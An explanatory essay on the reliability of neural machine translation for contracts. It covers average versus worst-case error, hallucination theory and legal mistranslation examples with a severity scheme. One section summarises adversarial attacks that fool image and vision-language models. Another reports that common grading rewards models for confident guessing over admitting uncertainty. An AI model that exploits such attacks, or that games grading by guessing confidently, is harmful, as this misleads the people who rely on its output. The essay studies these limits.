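# How far to trust the output of a neural network, and when a human must check it: the case of contract translation

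## What it means for an answer to be approximately right

Machine translation uses software to translate text from one language into another. Nearly all current translation software runs on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A good network does most of its task well, but any single answer may be wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

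A neural network's output is an approximation, which means it is close to correct on average over many inputs, with no guarantee for any one of them. That is good enough for a restaurant menu, but in a contract one wrong word can change who owes what, and the person relying on the translation often cannot read the original.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The sums pass through further layers of the same kind until the last layer produces the output numbers. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, uses the standard example of handwritten digits, where the inputs are the pixels of a picture and the outputs are scores for the ten digits. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. Training feeds in a picture of a 2, compares the scores with the correct label, and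 expresses the gap as a single number, the error. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates whether each weight should go up or down to reduce the error, and gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. Training repeats this process through the whole collection of pictures many times.

What training lowers is an average. For N examples it is

average error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example N) / N

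The worst-case error, meaning the largest error on any single input, appears nowhere in that formula. Suppose one network has an error of 0 on 999 examples and an error of 100 on the last. Its average error is 0.1. A second network with an error of 1 on every example has an average ten times as high and a worst case a hundred times lower. By the measure that training uses, the first network is the better one. (Mathematicians have proved results about how far the two measures can come apart.)

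The finished network also gives answers for inputs that were not in its training data, which is the point of building it. The answer tends to be good if the new input lies among familiar examples, but there is much less reason to expect a good answer further away from them. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, tested this in 1997 on small networks trained to repeat the number they were given. He trained them only on even numbers. They did well on those numbers and on some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15, for example. Those networks were tiny by later standards, but the failure is worth remembering because someone who saw only the 14, and not the 15, could not tell that it was wrong.

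### How software produces a translation

Engineers train a dedicated translation system on a very large number of passages paired with human translations. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as numbers. From the source text and the translation so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the translation and repeats the calculation until it reaches a token that marks the end. In training, the error is large wherever the network gave a low probability to the word the human translator chose.

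A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, also writes one token at a time, but its training starts with predicting the next token in an enormous body of general text. Translation is then one of many tasks it can do on request. The system in *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate between English and eleven Indian languages with no extra training. A search program looked up existing translations of similar text, and the request to the model included them as examples.

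The two kinds of system have become harder to tell apart. Google built its translation model TranslateGemma on a general language model, Gemma 3. DonanımHaber's *Google, yeni çeviri ailesi TranslateGemma’yı tanıttı* describes a later training stage that used other programs to score the translations and adjusted the model towards higher scores. Some systems also write several drafts. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. In their tests, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

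All of this is aimed at better translations in general. None of it puts a floor under the quality of one particular clause.

### Marcus's claim of 2018

Marcus's essay lists ten limits of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. The ninth is that deep learning "works well as an approximation" but people often cannot fully trust its answers, because the systems are "quite good at some large fraction of a given domain, yet easily fooled". He attributes this partly to the other problems on his list, many of which he regards as forms of the same difficulty with inputs unlike the training data.

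Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages. When they inserted a distracting sentence into each passage, mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

Most of the other examples are pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images by a process modelled on evolution, repeatedly making random changes and keeping the image that scored highest for a label such as "school bus". People could not recognise the resulting patterns, but a well-known network labelled them as everyday objects with over 99% confidence. It labelled yellow and black stripes as a school bus. When they retrained a digit-reading network to reject such images, another round of evolution produced images that fooled it again. Marcus also cites the captioning system of *Show and Tell* (2014), which described a parking sign covered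 in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that a network classified as a rifle. The best-known case is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers, which a network in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) misclassified in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

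### What has happened to the image examples since

These examples are now dated, and the stop sign example was disputed before Marcus published, in a 2017 reply titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The attacks were meant to hide a sign from the car, not to make the car misread it. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although an attack on certain functions worked every time. A product can therefore be much harder to fool than the network inside it. Part of the reason here seems to be that the cars store a sign once they have detected it, so an attack has to succeed at every moment until the car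 has passed.

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can still make a neural network misread it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard image network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0% when an attacker may make such changes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that equally slight changes led a recent vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to give false descriptions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) reports that randomly altering an image before the model processes it undoes much of the damage. But Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes progress as flat in Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool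 AI Models*, with no significant breakthrough in five years.

These numbers are less worrying than they look for someone with a contract to translate, because in each experiment researchers deliberately searched for an input that would fail. The experiments prove that such inputs exist, often very close to inputs that the network handles well, but they don't measure how often one occurs when nobody is searching for it.

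Tests with merely unusual pictures come closer to the contract case. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on altered versions of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or a logo with an extra stripe. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but on the altered ones they counted correctly only 17.05% of the time on average. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on sixteen newer models. It used different pictures, so comparing the two results does not show whether models have improved. The newer models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the strongest models available, had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, behind two smaller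 models that anyone can download. Most of these runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on added about four points in the four models where the researchers tried it.

So Marcus's distinction still holds, though his examples are dated. Whether the gap will close as models improve is still disputed, and Marcus has kept to his view, most plainly in the title of *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

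### Three questions about one contract

A buyer has to decide whether to sign a supply contract of 200 clauses based on a machine translation, because they cannot read the original. A clause here is the unit of contract text that the software translates and that people count and check. A critical error is a translation error that changes a right, duty, amount, date or remedy under the contract. For example, if the original says that the supplier must replace defective goods and the translation says that the supplier "may" replace them, that one word is a critical error, even though the translation reads fluently.

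The buyer could ask how good the system is on average. Public comparisons mostly measure this, and the result depends heavily on the test. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, calls one widely used test set mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 set significantly harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) pleads in its subtitle for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. An average also combines all kinds of flaws, so a translation with a slightly clumsy phrase in every clause may score worse than one that is elegant throughout but reverses the meaning of the liability clause.

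A better question for the buyer is how often the system makes an error that matters. A system's reliability is how rarely it makes such errors on the inputs and under the conditions in which people actually use it. To measure it, someone has to decide which errors matter and then count them in contracts like this one.

A buyer may know that a system gets one clause in 200 badly wrong and still not know whether clause 117 is the one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an experiment with FACET, software that scores translations without a correct version to compare them with. Adding a consistency check changed the scores of 2,726 out of 26,885 items, about 10%, but left the ranking of the translation systems almost unchanged. Someone choosing a system could therefore ignore the difference between the two versions of FACET, but someone judging a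 single passage could not, because its score might depend on which version they ran.

### The chance that the contract contains an error

Suppose each of the contract's 200 clauses has a 0.5% chance of a critical error. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration.

The chance that a given clause is free of critical errors is then 0.995. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in clause 12 makes a mistake in clause 13 neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 200 clauses are free of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one critical error is what remains:

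1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A system that gets 99.5% of clauses right has a 63% chance of making at least one critical error in a contract. That chance falls to 18% if the critical error rate is 0.1% per clause, and rises to 87% if the rate is 1%. To bring it down to 5%, the system could make no more than one critical error in about 3,900 clauses.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of this calculation, because errors often share a cause. In the counting tests of Alzahrani and colleagues, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number for the object, so the models were mostly repeating one mistake. Applying this result to contracts is an analogy, but the same thing could happen there. If the software mistranslates a defined term, the error can recur in every clause that uses the term.

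Two hypothetical cases illustrate the effect of clustered errors. In the first, the 200 clauses form 40 groups of five, and each group has a 0.5% chance of all five clauses being wrong. In the second, clauses fail independently, but nine in ten contracts are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per clause, and one in ten is hard, with a rate of 4.1%. In both cases, the overall error rate is 0.5% per clause, or an average of one wrong clause per contract.

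| How errors fall | Chance of at least one critical error | Average number of wrong clauses in a contract that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| In groups of five clauses | 18% | 5.5 |
| Mostly in hard contracts | 26% | 3.8 |

When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer contracts, but each affected contract tends to have more of them. This can help a reviewer, since finding one wrong clause is a reason to look for others like it. Clustering also makes the overall error rate a poor guide to any particular contract. In the last case, the chance of at least one critical error is 18% for an easy contract and over 99% for a hard one, and a buyer who cannot read the original may be unable to tell which kind it is.

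## Why a network that is good on average still fails in places

In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 randomly chosen points from a curve, a slow wave with fast ripples on it. The network took in one number and returned one number. Because the curve comes from a formula, anyone can compute the right answer at every point and see where the network goes wrong. After training, its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. The curve spans about three units from bottom to top, so the average error was about 0.1% of that span and the largest was about 6%.

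In a further 8,640 experiments, one network learned to copy another from between 100 and 100,000 examples. The largest error stayed clearly above the average error. For networks with a single input, it also seemed to stop shrinking at some point, however many examples the copy received. In one plotted case, the original network had narrow spikes in its output that fell between the examples, and the copy missed them.

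### What a guarantee for every input would take

Berner and colleagues also proved that better training methods would not close this gap. Suppose a method must guarantee an error of at most ε on every input, whatever the target, as long as some network of a given size could represent that target exactly. The number of examples m that it needs is then at least

m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d × (1/ε)^d

Here d is how many numbers the network takes as input, and Ω is a quantity that depends on the size of the network and the limits on its weights. Because d is an exponent, halving the permitted error doubles the bound for a network with one input but multiplies it by 32,768 for a network with fifteen. Berner and colleagues consider a network with fifteen inputs, seven layers, weights no larger than 2 and a permitted error of 1/1024. The formula gives roughly 10^160 examples, far more than the number of atoms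 in the universe.

Achieving a small average error requires far fewer examples. The number needs to grow only polynomially with d, for example as d² or d³, rather than exponentially, as 2^d.

If we divide the range of each input into ten parts, one input gives ten cells, which ten well-placed examples can cover. Fifteen inputs give 10^15 cells, so any realistic collection of examples leaves nearly all of them empty. A target that is flat everywhere and one that is flat except for a spike inside an empty cell agree on every example. No training method can distinguish them from those examples, so the network it produces must be badly wrong where the spike would be for at least one of the two targets. Letting the method choose its own examples during training doesn't help, because there are still too many cells to cover. But the spike takes up at most one part in 10^15 of the input space, so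 missing it hardly changes the average error.

The theorem assumes that we know only what kind of network could represent the target, and it shows only that every method fails on at least one such target. It therefore doesn't imply that a translation system needs 10^160 examples. Berner and colleagues leave open whether failure is typical. They point out that other kinds of target are easy, such as a polynomial of degree below m, which m points determine completely. Their proof covers only networks built from one simple kind of unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They left transformers, the design behind nearly all current translation software, to future work.

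*Hallucinations of AI Science Models*, an article on the mathematician John D. Cook's website, gives more reasons for optimism about such results. The functions a network has to approximate in practice are often smooth or combinations of simpler functions. Real data also usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the article says this is certainly true for common language tasks. Most combinations of input numbers don't correspond to any sentence, so it doesn't matter what a translation network does with them.

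These are good objections to the enormous numbers, but they don't refute the mechanism. Where there is little training data, a network can be very wrong without raising its average error much. Berner and colleagues believe this causes hallucinations in machine translation, among other problems, though they did not test it.

### Why writing valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, leads to hallucinations even if everything in the training data is true. A hallucination is a statement that is plausible but false.

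The proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether an existing text is valid. It starts with a list of all plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. The model gives each text a probability, and its generative error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors.

The model can then be used to classify texts as valid or as errors. A text is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training data, and all of these are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. The misclassification rate is the share of test texts that are classified wrongly.

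Some of the judge's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, and the judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model therefore writes each accepted error more than twice as often as that error appears in the test.

The remaining mistakes are valid texts that the judge rejects. If they make up a share b of the training source, they make up b/2 of the test, because the training source supplies half of it. If the model imitates its source well, a share of about b of its own writing also falls below the threshold. Call the difference between the two shares δ. Little of that writing can be valid, at most V/E, because there are only V valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least b − δ − V/E, consists of errors.

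Adding the two parts together gives

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, training could still reduce the error by scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down together.

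The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a person whose birthday is missing from the training data. If the answer "I don't know" is excluded, there are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false. With no evidence to favor any of them, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid statement, but that statement makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

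### From one birthday to 20% of them

To turn this into an error rate for birthdays in general, Kalai and colleagues had to estimate how many are missing from the training data. They used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item from a source will be new is about equal to the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

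If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from the data. No pattern connects a name with a date, so the model can only guess these, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

That figure leaves out some correction terms. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

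error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, E is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18.9% instead of 20%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, because the proof is looser for small collections, not because the model would do better. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method whose error rate is no higher than about s, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

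The calculation assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training data mention them. If they ask mostly about celebrities, the model will do better.

Kalai tried this with his own birthday. He asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. By contrast, models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in the training data, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work.

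Rarity isn't the only cause. Language models are well known for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

### Why the model answers anyway

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce such errors. A model could avoid most of these errors by answering "I don't know" to questions about rare birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages that answer.

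Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability q of being right scores q points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better even when q is 1/365. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess scores q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when q is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when q is above t.

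Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, which favors versions that guess over those that admit they don't know. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors.

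In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested what happens to a simple safeguard under this kind of grading. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The published scores give these results:

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
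|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, because it held back some right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can be cautious when the penalty is high and guess when there is none. When they did this, the check improved all four models' scores, even with no penalty. In that case, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

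This kind of grading applies only loosely to translation, because translation tests usually award degrees of quality rather than marking answers right or wrong. But a system that left a difficult clause blank would still score worse than one that wrote something plausible, so there is a similar incentive to translate everything.

### Whether such errors are inevitable

The bound applies only to reasonably well-calibrated pretrained models, before any further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a list of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. In its web article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, though it expects that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

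Models can decline to answer when they don't know, but they differ greatly in how reliably they do it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models were asked about 200 invented species of microbe and told they could answer "NA". The best model, gpt-5-nano, gave a false answer 0.5% of the time, and the worst, the small open model llama-3.2-3b-instruct, did so 92% of the time.

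*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that hallucination is inevitable. One of its arguments takes any list of models, assigns each model a question, and defines the correct answer as something other than what that model would answer, so every model on the list fails at least once. The paper also claims that each model fails infinitely often, but the proof as printed shows only one failure per model. This kind of argument doesn't help someone with a contract to translate, because the "correct" answers are chosen only to make the models wrong, and the proof doesn't show how often a model fails on questions that people really ask.

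In the preprint *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) conclude that a model cannot avoid hallucination by giving up calibration if it innovates, by which they mean producing statements absent from its training data. True statements are rare among those a model has not seen, so if it cannot tell which are true, most of the probability it gives to new statements will go to false ones.

More training data alone cannot remove the errors while the model keeps producing new statements, because the bound that Das and Srivastava derive does not weaken as the data grows. An earlier bound, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024, did weaken unless one made an extra assumption, which left open the possibility that enough data would remove the errors.

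The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for most of translation. Nearly every translated clause is absent from the training data, yet many are still correct, because vocabulary and grammar make some new sentences much more likely to be right than others. The result therefore applies only to the parts of a translation where no pattern helps.

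### Where a contract is most exposed

Most of what a translator needs is in the source text. If a clause says that payment is due within 45 days, the software only has to carry the number over, a pattern it has met many times. A mistranslation contradicts the text in the request, so it is less like a wrong birthday than like another error that Kalai and colleagues describe. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, because it processes pieces of words rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counted correctly.

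The legal meaning of a rare term, like a person's birthday, often can't be worked out from the surrounding text. It is a matter of convention, as is the expression a lawyer in the other country would use for it. The German word *Rücktritt*, for example, ordinarily means a resignation. In a contract it means withdrawal, after which the parties return what they have received, whereas *Kündigung* ends a contract only for the future. Both words probably appear thousands of times in a good system's training data, but the equivalent pair in a language with few translated contracts might appear once or not at all. If the system chose the wrong term, a buyer relying on the translation would be mistaken about whether they could get their money back.

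A translation system can get an unusual clause wrong even if every word in it is common. Suppose a supplier is not liable for late delivery unless it failed to give notice, except where the buyer already knew of the delay. This combination may be new to the software, and it looks very similar to the much more common clause without the exception. The case resembles the narrow spike between two examples, because a small change in the text causes a large change in what the correct translation must convey. The models that counted the usual number of legs on an altered animal made a similar mistake, and a translation system could likewise produce the usual clause instead of the one on the page. This is an analogy, since neither theorem is about translation and neither group tested contracts.

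The other danger is that a contract may differ from the texts used to measure the network's average error. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question is unlikely to appear in that form in the training data, and some models may get it wrong. Berner and colleagues mention distribution shift as one situation where a small average error isn't enough, because the average gives little weight to inputs that were rare in the data used to calculate it.

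A hypothetical system shows how much this can matter. Suppose it makes a critical error in 0.1% of ordinary clauses and 5% of unusual ones:

| | Share of unusual clauses | Critical errors per clause | Chance of at least one in 200 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test documents | 1% | 0.15% | 26% |
| A specialised contract | 30% | 1.57% | 96% |

The system is the same in both rows and has become no worse at any type of clause. Its error rate is still more than ten times as high in the specialised contract, and the test result would have given the buyer no warning. (The last column assumes that errors are independent.)

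Better data can fill a particular gap, either through more translated contracts that use a rare term or through a glossary, supplied with the request, that gives the model the right equivalent. But someone has to know about the gap first, and each new contract can contain terms and combinations that nobody thought to include.

### Why the wording stays smooth

A translation can read well where it is wrong, and this happens more often than it used to. Kalai and colleagues describe the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model used only "out of", so it could not choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence began with "She" half the time and "He" the other half, the model had to be wrong at least half the time, and any reader could see the mistake.

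Current models rarely produce nonsense because they learn grammar well, since every sentence in the training data is an example of it. Kalai and colleagues explain in the 2026 article that recurring patterns such as grammar and spelling lead to few errors, while one-off facts lead to many. When a text moves from a common subject to a rare one, its facts and terms appear less often in the training data but the grammar is the same, so the output becomes less accurate while remaining fluent. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for researchers in the life sciences, similarly explains that a model can produce confident output that is wrong because it predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts.

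The way software writes a translation also hides its uncertainty. Suppose a clause is about to name the buyer's remedy, and the network gives "withdraw from" a probability of 40%, "terminate" 35% and "suspend" 25%. All three would be grammatical and plausible in a contract. The program picks "withdraw from" and writes the rest of the clause to fit, so the result reads just as it would have if the probability had been 99%. A human translator who was this unsure might look the term up or leave a note in the margin, but the software gives the buyer a clean sentence with no sign that "terminate" was almost as likely.

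## Deciding which translation errors matter in a contract

Counting wrong words is a poor way to grade a translated contract. Suppose the buyer's supply contract is in German and includes the clause *Der Lieferant liefert die Ware an das vom Käufer benannte Lager* ("The supplier delivers the goods to the warehouse the buyer has named"). If the software writes "The supplier furnishes the ware at the from the buyer nominated storehouse", about half the words are wrong or misplaced, but the buyer still knows who has to deliver what, and where.

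Another clause reads *Diese Klausel beschränkt die Haftung für Folgeschäden nicht*, which means "This clause does not limit liability for consequential loss". Consequential loss includes the profit a factory loses while it waits for a replacement part. If the software leaves out the last word, *nicht*, the translation becomes "This clause limits liability for consequential loss", which is good English but means the opposite. A buyer who relied on that translation might never claim for the profit lost while the factory stood still for a week.

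A reviewer who reads both languages should grade translation errors by their legal effect. They check whether the original and the translation agree on who must do what, by when, for how much, and what the other side can do about a breach. If the two differ on any of these points, the error is critical, even if only one letter is wrong. The buyer can't make this comparison, but they can tell the reviewer which clauses the deal depends on.

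### Small changes with large effects

German often expresses a duty with the verb *haben*. *Der Lieferant hat die Ware zu versichern* means that the supplier must insure the goods. If the translation is "The supplier may insure the goods", the buyer doesn't know about a right they have, and might pay for a second policy. The opposite mistake is usually worse. If the original only permits insurance and the translation requires it, the buyer relies on cover that may not exist, and finds out after a lorry has burned. (The English word "shall" adds a difficulty of its own, because drafters mostly use it for duties but sometimes for plain statements about the future. "Must" is safer.)

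A translation can also keep a negation but change its meaning. *Der Käufer muss die Ware nicht prüfen* means that the buyer need not inspect the goods. But *muss nicht* looks like "must not", and a translation with those words would forbid an inspection that the contract makes optional.

Translation software can introduce an error by copying a number unchanged. Germans write one thousand five hundred as 1.500, so if the software leaves the point in place, an English reader will take a minimum order of *1.500 Tonnen* to be one and a half tonnes. The date 04.03.2027 is 4 March in Germany, but an American would read it as 3 April. If the contract renews for a year unless the buyer gives notice by that date, a buyer who reads it as 3 April and gives notice on 20 March is too late and has to take another year's deliveries.

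Units carry the same risk. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, told the BBC she had seen an AI translation that turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", according to Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish report on the BBC's article. That error makes a dose a thousand times too high. In a supply contract, *höchstens 5 µg Blei pro Liter* allows at most 5 micrograms of lead per litre. With "5 mg" in the translation, the buyer would think they had agreed to a limit a thousand times higher.

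A translation from German can reverse the parties, because German allows the object to come before the subject. In *Dem Käufer erstattet der Lieferant die Kosten der Rücksendung*, the buyer comes first, but the article *dem* marks the buyer as the one who receives the money. The sentence means that the supplier reimburses the buyer for the cost of returning goods. Software that assumed the more common order, with the subject first, would write "The buyer reimburses the supplier", which gets every noun right but makes the wrong party pay.

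Consistent wording matters more in a contract than in most writing. Suppose clause 1 defines *Ware* as the machines and their control software, and the translation calls this "the Goods". In clause 14 the supplier gives a two-year warranty on the *Ware*, but the translation uses "merchandise" there. Lawyers tend to assume that different words in a contract mean different things, so a reader could conclude that the warranty covers the machines and not the software. The opposite error is to translate two German terms with the same English word. *Gewährleistung* is the seller's liability for defects under the general law, and *Garantie* is a separate promise on top of it, but "warranty" is a common translation of both. If the contract shortens the *Gewährleistung* and leaves the *Garantie* unchanged, a translation that uses "warranty" for both would seem to contradict itself.

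A translation can get every word right and still put an exception in the wrong place:

- Original: *Der Lieferant haftet für Sachschäden sowie, außer bei leichter Fahrlässigkeit, für Produktionsausfälle.*
- Correct: "The supplier is liable for property damage and, except in cases of slight negligence, for lost production."
- Faulty: "Except in cases of slight negligence, the supplier is liable for property damage and lost production."

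The exception in the German contract applies only to lost production, but the faulty translation extends it to property damage. Counting wrong words would not reveal this error, because the clause contains none. If the supplier's technician damages €80,000 worth of equipment through carelessness that counts as slight, the buyer has a claim under the German contract but not under the translation.

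An omitted sentence is the hardest of these errors for the buyer to suspect, because the rest of the translation may be correct. Suppose the original reads *Mängel hat der Käufer innerhalb von sieben Tagen zu melden. Andernfalls gilt die Ware als genehmigt*. This means that the buyer must report defects within seven days, and that otherwise the goods count as accepted. If the software leaves out the second sentence, the buyer knows the deadline but not the consequence of missing it. A buyer who reports a serious defect on the tenth day may think an apology is enough, even though they have already lost their remedy.

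### Two errors that a legal translator found

Those clauses are invented, but the BBC's October 2026 article includes a real case involving legal documents. According to Таралеж's *Ерата на AI*, a Bulgarian report on the article, a client translated some documents with AI and then asked Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, to check them. She found two serious errors near the beginning.

One error was in the translation of *le demandeur*, which in a French lawsuit means the claimant, the person who brings the case. According to Realtid, the software wrote "the requester". An English reader might work out who this was, since a lawsuit usually has only two sides. But "requester" is not a role in an English court, and if "claimant" appeared elsewhere in the document, the reader could think the two words referred to different people.

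The other phrase was *Madame X, épouse Y*, a standard way to identify Mrs X as the wife of Mr Y. *Épouse* can be the noun "wife" or a form of the verb "to marry". The software translated it as the verb, so in the translation Mrs X was marrying Y. This error would be little more than embarrassing in a contract to buy office chairs, but it could matter a great deal if Mrs X were selling the family home. In some countries, including France, a married person generally cannot sell the family home without the other spouse's consent, and a buyer who thought Mrs X was not yet married might not ask for that consent.

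### Terms with no equivalent

Some legal terms have no correct translation because the other legal system lacks the thing they refer to. In English law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives or promises something in return, called consideration (the main exception is a promise in a formal document called a deed). German law has no general requirement of consideration. Suppose the buyer is English and proposes an amendment under English law: "In consideration of £1, the supplier extends the warranty by one year." The £1 is there to make the promise binding, but to the German supplier it looks like an absurdly low price for the extension.

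The obvious German word for "consideration" is *Gegenleistung*, something given in return. It describes the exchange accurately, but a German reader would not learn from it that the promise might fail without the £1. Keeping the English word and adding a note would explain the rule, but would leave a foreign term in the middle of a German text. If the parties want German law to govern the amendment, the £1 probably has no purpose and a lawyer might delete it. In another clause, "the consideration payable on delivery" may mean only the price, and then *Preis* is fine.

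The best of these translations depends on the governing law and on what the parties want the phrase to achieve, so the choice belongs to a lawyer. A translator can help by marking the term as unresolved. If the translation uses *Gegenleistung* without a note, and the supplier misjudges whether a promise is binding as a result, the error is critical even though the word was defensible.

*What Happens When AI Translation Gets Idioms Wrong in Legal Contracts* (2026), by the translation company Ulatus, gives a similar example, "time is of the essence". Translated literally, the phrase sounds like a remark about punctuality. In a common-law contract, it lets the other side treat a missed deadline as a breach of the whole agreement. Love and Gupta, two lawyers who reviewed international disputes about translation, report that the arbitration tribunal in *Kiliç*, a case against Turkmenistan, made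 the general point that accurate translation takes "something more than a literal and word-for-word translation".

### Critical, major and minor errors

Translators commonly use severity levels, for example in MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which human annotators mark each error by type and severity. For a contract, three levels are enough if each one has a test based on legal effect:

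| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The translation gives a different right, duty, amount, date or remedy from the original | "The buyer reimburses the supplier" for "The supplier reimburses the buyer" |
| Major | The translation does not clearly give a wrong answer, but a careful reader could not be sure of the right one | "EUR 10,000 (one thousand euros)", where the original has ten thousand both times |
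| Minor | A careful reader would understand the same thing as a reader of the original, without guessing | "Storehouse" for "warehouse" |

The error in the example is major rather than critical because the reader can see that something is wrong and ask about it. If "EUR 1,000" appeared in both places, the error would be critical, because the reader would have no reason to ask.

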